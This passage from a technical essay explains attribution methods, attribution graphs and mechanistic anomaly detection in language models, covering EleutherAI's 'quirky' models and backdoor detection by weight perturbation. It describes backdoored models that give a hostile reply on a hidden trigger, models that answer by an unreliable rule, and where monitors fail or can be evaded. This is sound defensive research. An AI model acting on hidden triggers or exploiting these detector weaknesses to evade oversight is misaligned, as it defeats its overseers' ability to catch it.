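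D(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

Here x is the list of input values, μ is the list of their means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains each input's variance and each pair's covariance. For u and v, the formula becomes D² = (u² − 1.8uv + v²) / 0.19. At (2, 2), D² is 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.2, so the distance is about 2.1. At (2, −2), D² is 15.2 / 0.19 = 80, so the distance is about 8.9.

Statisticians often flag an observation if its D² exceeds a threshold that only 2.5% of normally distributed data would exceed. With two variables this threshold is 7.4, a distance of 2.7, so they would flag (2, −2) but not (2, 2). Yet z is at its mean on (2, −2) and deviates from it by 4, about two standard deviations, on (2, 2).

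No way of dividing the deviation could repair this, because the unit adds its inputs and discards their difference. The contributions of 2 and −2 might make a careful reader suspect that the input was unusual. But the contributions of 30 and −27 for z = 10u − 9v came from an input on which u and v agreed perfectly, so a reader can't tell from cancelling contributions whether the input was unusual or the weights oppose each other.

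### Dividing the distance itself

Since the distance captures what the deviation misses, one could divide the distance among the inputs instead. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, do this by taking Shapley values of D², with missing variables set to their means. The result is unusually simple. The contribution of variable k is

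φₖ = (xₖ − μₖ) × Σⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ) ωⱼₖ

where ωⱼₖ is the entry for variables j and k in Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix. No one has to go through the 2ⁿ sets of inputs, because the terms come up anyway in calculating D². On (2, −2), u and v each get 40 of the 80. *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) extends the method to observations that are whole tables of numbers.

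The dispute over missing inputs also affects how D² is divided. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser set missing inputs to their means instead of their conditional expectations, mainly to avoid extra assumptions and computation. On (3, 1), D² is 24.2, and their formula assigns 33.2 to u and −8.9 to v. The contribution of v is negative because moving v from its mean of 0 to 1 brings it closer to 2.7, its expected value when u = 3. With conditional expectations, u gets 16.1 and v gets 8.1, so the choice changes the sign of v's contribution.

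They also state that setting a variable to its mean gives the same distance as leaving it out, which is true of uncorrelated variables but not of u and v. If u is 2 and we leave v out, D² is 4. If we set v to 0, D² is 21, because 0 is an unlikely value for v when u is 2.

### Smearing

Engineers who monitor industrial processes faced similar problems long before anyone applied Shapley values to neural networks. A chemical plant may have dozens of correlated sensors, which a monitoring program combines into one or two measures of how abnormal the plant's state is. When a measure crosses its limit, a contribution plot shows how much each sensor contributed to it. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues explain in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* that these plots are popular because they require no records of earlier faults. But the plots suffer from smearing, in which a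 fault in one variable changes the contributions of others, so healthy variables may stand out and faulty ones may be hard to see.

Suppose three sensors measure the same temperature and normally agree. A monitoring program finds the closest pattern in which all three are equal and adds up the squared differences between the readings and that pattern. If one sensor is faulty and reads 3 too high, the deviations are (3, 0, 0) and the closest pattern is (1, 1, 1). The differences are 2, −1 and −1, so the sensors contribute 4, 1 and 1 to the sum, and the two healthy sensors together account for a third of it. If two sensors read 3 too high, the deviations are (3, 3, 0) and the closest pattern is (2, 2, 2). The contributions are then 1, 1 and 4, so the one healthy sensor accounts for two thirds of the sum.

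One remedy is to replace each sensor's reading in turn with the value that best fits the others, and measure how much the total discrepancy falls. With one faulty sensor, replacing its reading removes the whole discrepancy of 6, while replacing a healthy sensor's reading removes only 1.5. With two faulty sensors, though, replacing the healthy sensor's reading removes the whole discrepancy, so the method still attributes it to the wrong sensor.

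Dividing a unit's own weighted sum under independent sampling doesn't cause this smearing, because only inputs with nonzero weight can receive credit. Smearing is a risk when dividing a measure built from correlations, such as the Mahalanobis distance, or when using conditional sampling. The 0.9 that v received for z = u closely resembles a smeared fault, though supporters of conditional sampling would call it information about the data.

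### Grouping, decorrelating and reporting interactions

The simplest remedy is to report the total contribution of the correlated inputs. For z = 10u − 9v on (3, 3), u and v together contribute 3. For z = u on (2, 2), they together contribute 2 under either sampling method, so the two methods agree. In the newline feature, the two position paths add up to a small, nearly constant input that is unlikely to be mistaken for the cause.

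Aas and colleagues suggest grouping correlated inputs even with conditional sampling, because they find contributions harder to interpret when inputs depend on one another. They grouped their 28 banking measures into 12 clusters using a measure of how consistently each pair rose and fell together. They say their choice of measure and clustering method is not canonical, and other choices would produce other groups. Inputs in different groups may also remain somewhat correlated, in which case the two sampling methods can give different totals for the groups. Grouping also hides the individual contributions within a group. For z = u + v on (2, −2), it replaces contributions of 2 and −2 with a single 0.

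Another approach is to rewrite the unit in terms of uncorrelated inputs. Chen and colleagues call independent inputs the best case for attribution, and recommend research on finding a model's underlying independent factors. For u and v, the sum s = u + v and the difference d′ = u − v are uncorrelated, with variances of 3.8 and 0.2. The unit z = 10u − 9v becomes 0.5s + 9.5d′. On (3, 3), s is 6 and d′ is 0, so the whole deviation of 3 comes from s. The new inputs also show that (2, −2) is unusual, because d′ is 4 there, or 8.9 of its standard deviations. For the unit z = u + v, one has to look at d′ itself to notice this, because z doesn't depend on it.

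The inputs can be decorrelated in more than one way, however. The inputs u and r = v − 0.9u are also uncorrelated, and the same unit can be written as 1.9u − 9r. On (3, 3), r is 0.3, so u contributes 5.7 and r contributes −2.7. The correlations give no reason to prefer this version to the other. With thousands of inputs, each new input could be a mixture of thousands of units, and someone would have to interpret it. Uncorrelated inputs are also independent only in special cases, such as when they jointly follow a bell curve. Skewed units that are usually off don't follow one, so the choice between sampling methods could still matter after a ReLU.

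Researchers can instead keep the original inputs and report interactions between pairs. For z = 10u − 9v, the variance of 19 consists of 100 from u alone, 81 from v alone and −162 from the pair. The large negative term shows that contributions from u and v will usually cancel. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser divide the squared Mahalanobis distance in a similar way. For the input (2, −2), the pair accounts for 76 of the total of 80, while u and v individually account for only 4, which matches the intuition that the combination is what is strange.

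One drawback is that a unit with 4,096 inputs has about 8.4 million pairs of inputs, so people would see only a selection. The pair terms in the distance also require Σ⁻¹, and estimating it takes more than 4,096 samples, preferably many more. Outliers among the samples can distort the estimate used to detect them. The standard estimators that resist outliers fail when more than half of the observations contain errors, which happens easily when each observation has thousands of entries and any of them can be wrong.

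A much easier precaution is to report the deviation in standard deviations next to the contributions. For z = 10u − 9v, a reader who saw "30 and −27, total 3, or 0.7 standard deviations" would know that the output was ordinary.

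## Do explanations of single inputs add up to a general one?

Splitting one activation shows why a unit fired on one input. To learn how the unit works in general, a researcher could split many activations and look for a pattern. For z, the small unit's total before the ReLU, a single split is enough. On x*, a is 3.8 above its mean and contributes 7.6, so its weight must be 2 on every input. Real networks are harder because one unit usually affects another through units that are on for some inputs and off for others.

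Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that turns on a later feature in one text. From that text alone, we can't tell whether English surnames would also turn on the later feature, or whether the later feature sometimes stays off when a Polish surname appears. But averaging over many texts doesn't show how much a connection between features mattered in any one of them. Dunefsky et al. therefore look for a way to separate the part of a connection that is the same for every input from the part that varies.

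### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these graphs.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature helps reproduce the output of its own neuron layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer research model, their largest transcoder has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active at a typical token. They then replace the neuron layers with these features. The resulting "replacement model" chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of test prompts.

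That isn't close enough to explain a particular output, so they adjust the replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the original neuron layer's output and the transcoder's imitation. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation (a rescaling of the model's internal state) at the values they had on this prompt. The adjusted model reproduces the original's output exactly, and each feature's input is now a plain weighted sum. The link from a source feature s to a target feature t is

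edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t on this prompt

The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so no further rule is needed to divide that input among them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a final step prunes the graph to the parts that most influence the output. The default settings remove about nine in ten features and other nodes, and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%.

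In one example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its graph has paths from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from there to the output "DAG". The researchers check such paths by suppressing features in the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72.

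### What the graph leaves unexplained

The differences that the researchers add back appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node sends input to later features but receives none, so its influence can't be traced further back. For a prompt that the research model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the words of the prompt, and the rest starts at error nodes. The problem can be much worse on strange inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues examined a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, which the model refused, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder probably imitates the model worst on text unlike its training data, which is a serious weakness for explaining outliers.

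Freezing attention also hides why the model attended where it did. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, a model can predict "Sally" by finding the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction.

Attribution graphs also leave out features that are off. On x*, the small unit's graph would divide the output as the basic version of LRP does, with no contribution from c. Ameisen and colleagues found a real case of this in a model that declines questions about people it doesn't know. Features for known people suppress its "can't answer" features, so explaining why it wrongly answers a question requires explaining why those features are off. The researchers identified the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about a famous person with prompts about an invented one.

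The edge from c is missing because the graph measures from zero. An attribution graph accounts for a feature's whole input on one prompt, not for how that input differs from usual. A feature that is equally active on every prompt can therefore have the largest edge. Ameisen and colleagues leave some of these features out of their simplified diagrams, including those that indicate that a prompt is a maths problem. They also suggest excluding whatever is present in a whole family of prompts, which would bring the graph somewhat closer to a comparison with the typical input.

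One could also subtract each edge's average over D. The results would add up to the deviation of the target's total input from its average, since the edges add up to the total input. But an edge that passes through attention can be unusually large because the source is unusually active or because the attention is unusually strong, and subtracting the average doesn't separate these two causes.

### Weights that hold for every input

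The edge formula offers a way to generalise. Some of the influence between two features goes directly through the model's shared internal state, without passing through attention or other features. The weight on this direct path is the same for every input. It is called a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it separately. It is the dot product of the direction in which the source feature writes to the shared state and the direction from which the target feature reads.

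Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that if a source feature strongly drove a target on one input, we can expect it to do so again on another, unless something new pushes the target down. They gave the example of a GPT-2 Small feature that is active inside square brackets. A feature for the opening bracket supplied 104% of its activation at one token and 314% at a later one, after a closing bracket had cancelled much of the feature's input. Both percentages fit the rule that opening brackets raise the feature's activation and closing brackets lower it.

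Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether fixed weights can turn a few local explanations into a general one. They picked features of GPT-2 Small at random and tried to work out what each responded to without seeing any text that activated it. For one feature, they traced a single strong activation back to features whose fixed weights from the vocabulary linked them to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside academic citations, and a second input supported this. When they looked at the text, the feature's strongest activations included one on the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They had only traced strong activations, so the test doesn't show whether the rule also covers weak ones.

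### Interference weights

Interpreting the fixed weights alone would be simpler still because it would need no prompt. The obstacle is superposition, the overlap of features that also complicates anomaly detection.

Suppose a network stores five features as directions in a plane, spaced 72° apart, and should output each feature unchanged. Ideally, the weight from each feature to itself would be 1 and every other weight would be 0. But directions 72° apart overlap by 0.31 and directions 144° apart overlap by −0.81, so the virtual weights between different features take those values. These are interference weights, which arise from the lack of space and are irrelevant or harmful to the network's task. The network can lower every output by 0.31 so that one active feature doesn't switch on its neighbours. But if both neighbours of a feature are on, it receives 0.62 and comes on by mistake. This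 seldom happens when features are rarely on together, and the mistaken activation would show up as an outlier.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the problem in small networks whose intended weights they knew. They trained a network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reproduce its input. In two copies trained from different random starting points, the real weights were clearly positive, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

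They then set a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of intended connections. Real and interference weights now overlapped in size, so ignoring the small ones would not separate them. They defined a real weight as one whose removal raises the network's loss by more than 0.0001, and tried substitutes that are easier to compute, including the weight's size and its average effect. These substitutes kept a much larger share of the useful effect than of the real weights, because the weights they missed mostly did little. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the note like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

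They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. If so, filtering out interference would give a cleaner account of ordinary behaviour and remove the causes of some outliers.

### Averaging over a dataset

Ameisen and colleagues found signs of interference in the 18-layer model. In a check of about 150 million tokens, they found that many features joined by very large positive virtual weights were never active together. They therefore scaled each virtual weight by how its source and target features activate on real text.

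Expected residual attribution (ERA) = V × E[s, counted only when t is on]

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) = V × E[s × t] / E[t]

ERA is roughly the average direct edge between the two features across attribution graphs for every token in the dataset. TWERA gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, since weak activations often have no clear meaning. These are the values for the small unit.

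| Input | Weight | ERA | TWERA | Edge on x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.40 | 7.10 | 8 |
| b | 1 | 0.34 | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| c | −1 | −0.03 | −0.41 | 0 |

ERA rates a and b as about equally important, because b is present in all the frequent weak firings. TWERA rates a as much more important than b, as someone interested in the large outputs would want.

Both measures underrate c. On 23.75% of inputs, b is 1.2 and a is 0, and c alone keeps the unit from firing. Both measures leave out these inputs because the unit is off. They count c only on the 2.5% of inputs where it lowers the output without reducing it to zero. A feature that always switched off its target unit would score exactly 0. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this problem with inhibition.

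In the research model, sorting by TWERA made the connections of a feature for naming games much easier to interpret. TWERA also gave high scores to many connections whose virtual weights were extremely small, so it does more than remove interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the scores depend on the dataset that supplies the activations, which makes TWERA less reliable as a description of the weights. A mean baseline has the same weakness because it also depends on the dataset.

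### Every weight in a one-layer model

The newline feature above comes from a one-layer language model that Turner, Wu and Batson describe in the Transformer Circuits Thread. With 2.9 million parameters and a shared state of 256 dimensions, the model is small enough to check interference directly. The researchers replaced its neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then calculated every virtual weight among its tokens, positions, features and outputs, along with the weights that determine attention. These total about 331 million, because each pair has its own weight instead of sharing the 256 dimensions.

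After reading "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". It adds up the scores from three paths. The direct path from the current token most favours " Mrs", the attention path favours "ely" and the neuron path favours "ATION". All three also score "E" fairly highly, so it has the highest total, but an explanation of any one path would have pointed to the wrong token.

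The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the predictions worse.

The researchers scored weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads straight to an output token, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × E[s² × p(1 − p)]

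where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability the model gives to that token. If the token is never plausible when the source is on, p stays near 0, and even a large weight has little effect. "IN" to "utions" scored about 1,000 times lower than the most effective weights from "IN". The connection to "E" moved up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

Helpfulness is how much removing a weight raises the model's loss on average, so it is positive for helpful weights and negative for harmful ones. It tests more directly than effectiveness whether a weight is interference, but it takes far more computation. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for every weight, over about 537 million tokens, and helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples.

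The largest raw weights were helpful for some features but not others. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and those weights were helpful. A feature for word endings in French and similar languages had its largest weights to Arabic script, and those weights had little effect or were harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic script down but left some harmful weights near the top. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each group was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed together.

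The researchers then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for guessing at random. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.)

| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

A rise of 0.01 means the model's typical probability for the correct token falls by about 1%, and a rise of 0.07 means it falls by about 7%. (Turner and colleagues round 0.07 up to 0.1.) Removing the same share of weights, chosen by size, did considerably more damage.

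However, 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, many times the number of parameters in the original model. Better scoring probably wouldn't help much, because 47.6% of a random sample of 7,765 weights had positive average helpfulness, though many of these averages were too close to zero to be sure of the sign. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require about 2.4% of the weights (8 million), and keeping 99% would require 13.6% (45 million). Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits". They suspect that the features are the wrong units, and that the model might look much simpler if described in different units.

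### The case that averages recover the mechanism

The one-layer study gives some support to averaging. Effectiveness averages local effects over the dataset, and the researchers found that it closely resembles their version of expected attribution. The weights with the highest effectiveness nearly always helped the model. If local effects didn't add up to anything general, these weights should have been no more helpful than the rest.

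Dunefsky and colleagues found that explanations of single inputs agreed with explanations based on the model's fixed weights in a narrower case. GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a year later than 1737. They traced one prompt, then ran all 100 versions with different last two digits in the first year. The features that varied most across these prompts received their strongest inputs from features for two-digit numbers. The fixed weights also linked them to two-digit numbers, although these make up only 100 of more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

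Ameisen and colleagues had similar success with addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They began with a graph for 36 + 59, then looked at the virtual weights among features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts. Most connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the original graph. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 promotes answers that end in 5. Both successes involved a narrow family of prompts, where interference from unrelated features hardly arises. Ameisen and colleagues write that their method as a whole falls short of the field's goal by "only offering a locally valid attribution graph".

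### Rare pathways

An average can be accurate and still omit what an outlier depends on. Suppose the small unit had a fourth input, e, with the same weight as a (2), and that e is 4 on one input in 10,000 and 0 otherwise. When e is on, it adds 8 to the total, exactly as a does on x*. But its ERA is 0.0008 and its TWERA about 0.015, roughly 500 times lower than those of a. Keeping only the top-scoring connections would drop e and leave the outliers it causes unexplained. A sample of 10,000 inputs also has a 37% chance of containing none where e is on, in which case e's weight would look exactly like interference.

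A small average increase in loss can hide the same problem. If removing 70% of the weights raises the loss by 0.01 nats on average, the increase might be spread evenly across tokens, or it might come entirely from one token in 1,000, with the loss on each rising by 10 nats. In those cases, the model would give the correct token about 1/22,000 of its original probability.

Opposite effects can also cancel. Turner and colleagues found that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of data to establish even the sign of its average effect. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in image generators and sums each feature's effects over positions. A feature that helps the target in one place and hurts it in another gets a small total, so the method also keeps a map of where each feature was active.

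GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", and it gives the same answer if the first two names swap places. Earlier work had treated the two sentences as one task, but Ge and colleagues found subtle differences between their circuits. An average of the two circuits would not exactly match the one the model uses for either sentence.

These objections apply to averages more than to fixed weights. The weight of e is 2 whether or not e ever appears, and comparing it with a's weight would reveal the danger. But finding out whether e ever occurs requires data, and the rarer the pathway, the more data it takes. A sample of about 150 million tokens, as in Ameisen and colleagues' check, would have only a 14% chance of including a pair of features that are on together once in a billion tokens.

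### Describing the graphs automatically

Combining graphs from different prompts also requires matching their parts, which can be difficult even when the model behaves the same way on each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They therefore group similar features by hand into "supernodes", which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

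Arora and colleagues automate the grouping with a system called ADAG. For each neuron in a graph, the system records how much each earlier token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. Two neurons count as similar on a prompt only if both records match. The system averages this similarity over the prompts where both neurons appear, groups the neurons, and has a language model describe each group. It scores the descriptions by simulation and correlation, as with the global descriptions discussed earlier.

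ADAG was tested on questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. For eight groups of neurons, its automatic descriptions of what activated the neurons scored 0.77 on average, about the same as human labels (0.78). Its descriptions of what the neurons promoted scored 0.81, against 0.65 for human labels. ADAG also found groups of neurons responsible for harmful medical advice in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

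The scores show that the descriptions fit the prompts that produced them, but not that they would fit others. ADAG's averaging can also hide exceptions. If two neurons behave identically on 99 prompts and oppositely on one, their average similarity is 0.99, and ADAG will very likely group them together. ADAG does leave out prompts where only one of the two neurons appears, so rare pairs don't score low just because they are rare.

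*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also groups features by concept, and calls features "scaffolds" if they appear in two graphs with the same group label. Scaffolds are reasonable candidates for a general mechanism because they recur. Features that appear in only one graph are harder to judge, since they may be noise or reflect something unusual about that prompt.

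### A test of aggregation

The one-layer model would suit a direct test because researchers can compute all its weights. For each of a few hundred features, they could set aside the most extreme activations, such as the top 1 in 100,000, and rank the feature's incoming weights by their average effect on the remaining activations. They could then use only the top-ranked weights to predict the activations they had set aside.

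If the predictions were about as good on the outliers as on ordinary inputs, and the main contributors matched those found by explaining each outlier separately, the explanations of single inputs would add up to a general one for that model. If the predictions failed on the outliers, the researchers could restore the discarded weights that mattered most in the separate explanations of some outliers, then test on the rest. If this helped much more than restoring the same number of random weights, it would show that averaging had dropped rare but real pathways. If the separate explanations also failed, the problem would be the attribution method or the features, and the researchers would learn little about averaging from the test.

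The number of weights also matters. If good predictions required 50 million weights, the explanations of single inputs would add up mathematically but would not give anyone a general explanation. The researchers would also need to repeat the ranking on more data. If the list of important weights stopped changing as the data grew, that would be good evidence that few pathways were missing, but if the list kept growing, it would mean that each new dataset contained outliers that the previous average could not explain.

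## Do explanations of normal variation catch abnormal inputs in practice?

Comparing causes works for the small unit, since ARC's rule flagged (0, 9, 0) and passed x*. Nobody has built such a rule for a large language model, because nobody can yet explain such a model's ordinary behaviour well enough. Researchers have instead tested an easier method, which estimates how much each part of a model contributes to its answer, records what those contributions usually look like, and flags inputs on which they look different. To justify the extra work, this method should beat a detector that only measures how far the raw activations lie from their usual values.

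### Models with two ways of answering

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared the two kinds of detector on "quirky" language models. It trained these models to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt names Alice, and by a fixed, unreliable rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. The detector learns what is normal from Alice's questions alone and then has to pick out Bob's. It is trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, so it must also avoid flagging harmless differences such as difficulty.

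The researchers score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. In the first version of the experiment, a simple detector averaged 0.95. But it could have succeeded by detecting that the word "Alice" was missing, so the researchers replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They trained the detector on four of the Alice-like names and used the other twelve in the test. Nearly every task was then at least as hard as before.

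A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can miss most abnormal inputs when false alarms must be rare. If its scores for normal and abnormal inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and it is set to raise a false alarm on 1% of normal inputs, it catches only about 20% of abnormal ones.

### What the detectors measure

The simplest detectors read the model's activations at various layers. Attribution-based detectors use attribution patching, which estimates how much the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if an attention head's output were replaced by its mean. The estimate multiplies the head's difference from its mean by a gradient, which is the gradient-times-difference split described earlier, applied to the model's answer. A variant called probe shift compares the effect on the model's answer with the effect on a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer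 from an earlier layer.

The researchers also tried the features of a sparse autoencoder, the output of a normalising flow (a network that reshapes activations into a simpler distribution), a probe for common misconceptions, and the model's sensitivity to rephrased questions.

Each detector then needs a scoring rule. These are the main ones.

| Score | How it works | What it looks at |
|---|---|---|
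| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the trusted mean, allowing for correlations | One input |
| Local outlier factor | How sparsely trusted examples surround the input, compared with its neighbours | One input |
| Count of new features | Number of active autoencoder features that never fired on trusted data | One input |
| Likelihood ratio | Compares a bell curve fitted to the trusted data with one fitted to the test data | Whole test batch |
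| Quantum entropy | Gives extra weight to directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data | Whole test batch |

The batch scores see all the test questions at once, but no labels showing which are Bob's.

### Activations did about as well as contributions

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the attribution-based methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. The team's 2025 paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, gives scores averaged over the tasks for two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

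| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Autoencoder, count of new features | not tested | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (whole batch) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

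On Mistral, the misconception probe scored 0.642 and the rephrasing test scored 0.506, which is no better than guessing. Combining contributions with activations didn't help. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations scored 0.871 in the team's first report and 0.816 in the later paper, so differences of a few hundredths mean little here.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. This table uses the local outlier factor throughout, with scores combined across layers.

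| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | not given | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
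| Hemispheres of cities | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583 | 0.537 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.410 |

On Mistral, attribution's average score of 0.850 includes the squaring task, which the activation average leaves out. Over the nine tasks that both cover, activations average 0.846 and attribution 0.837, so attribution no longer has its small lead.

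The Llama averages include three tasks (hemispheres, sentence implication and science questions) on which the model never learned to answer differently for Bob, so a detector has little to find. On the other seven tasks, the averages are 0.843 for activations, 0.829 for attribution and 0.904 for quantum entropy, which puts Llama closer to Mistral than the published averages do. But five of those seven tasks are arithmetic. On city populations, Llama did learn Bob's rule, yet every detector stayed close to chance.

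Attributions had their largest advantage over activations on sentence implication with Mistral, where they scored 0.957 and activations scored 0.513. The 2025 paper describes a number of similar cases in which activations did no better than chance and attributions did modestly better. The reverse was much less common. Activation detectors also agreed closely with one another across tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their AUROCs, while the correlation between an activation detector and an attribution detector was 0.60. So attributions contain different information from activations, even if they are the weaker signal on average.

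The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8 at spotting adversarial inputs to an ordinary image classifier. On a classifier trained to resist such inputs, it did no better than chance, while attribution did slightly better than chance.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* describes the Llama results as "discouraging" because the model could behave unusually without the detectors reliably flagging it. The researchers found that the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance, predicted a detector's success well. In the 2025 paper, no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The team then gave the work a lower priority.

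### Why whole batches did better

A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations, which makes it hard to detect abnormal inputs one at a time. Suppose the activations of normal inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and abnormal inputs are shifted by 3 in a single direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91, and the shift adds only 9, so a detector using this distance has an AUROC of 0.53. A detector that measured only the shifted direction would have an AUROC of 0.98.

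A large enough batch can reveal the direction. If half its inputs are abnormal, the variance along that direction is 3.25 instead of 1. Quantum entropy uses this difference, and it was the best method on both models.

The advantage depends on how the researchers built the test. Bob's questions were common in the test data and all followed one rule. If one input in 1,000 were abnormal, the variance would be 1.009, and random variation in the other directions would hide it. EleutherAI adds that if every anomaly is of a new type, there is nothing to learn from a batch. Batch scoring also can't stop the first failure, because it needs a collection of inputs the model has already processed.

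### Changing the weights instead of reading the activations

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether a set of trusted inputs can account for the model's behaviour on a new one. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record the loss on every input after each change. If two inputs rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. The test inputs have no correct labels, so the researchers measure the loss against the model's own original answer. They flag an input as anomalous if its losses correlate weakly with those of the trusted inputs.

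The small unit shows why this can work. Suppose we repeatedly add small, independent random amounts to its three weights and its constant, and record the output. The outputs on x* and on (4, 0.8, 1), another input that makes the unit fire strongly, have a correlation of 0.97, because most of the variation comes from the weight on a. The outputs on (0, 9, 0) and (4, 0.8, 1) have a correlation of only 0.21. These correlations distinguish (0, 9, 0) from x* without dividing either activation among the inputs.

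The method is a form of influence function, which estimates how much one example affects a model's behaviour on another. The researchers sample the weights using a noisy version of training that keeps the weights close to their original values. They use correlation rather than covariance because losses on abnormal inputs tend to vary more, which would distort the comparison.

The main test was on image classifiers with backdoors, in 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The score is 0.5 with no defence, rises as fewer attacks succeed, and falls if accuracy on normal images drops. The best new method that judges one image at a time averaged 0.928, against 0.833 for the best earlier defence. A version that compares all the test images with one another reached 0.972, so batches helped here too. The scores for the new methods and two of the earlier defences use whichever threshold worked best,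 which someone using a detector in practice couldn't choose in advance. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the new method scored 0.63 and the best earlier defence 0.59, so neither did much better than no defence.

The comparison with activation-based detectors uses language models that give a fixed hostile reply when the prompt meets a hidden condition. The table gives AUROCs, and the middle column shows the best of four activation-based detectors in each test.

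| Test | Best activation-based detector | Change in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Marker in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B, after 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| The same, after 4,096 examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Marker in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, after 1,024 examples | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| The same, after 4,096 examples | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography suggests a particular job, Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |

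Keenan and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that models can evade activation-based detectors, and argue that their method avoids this weakness because it never reads activations.

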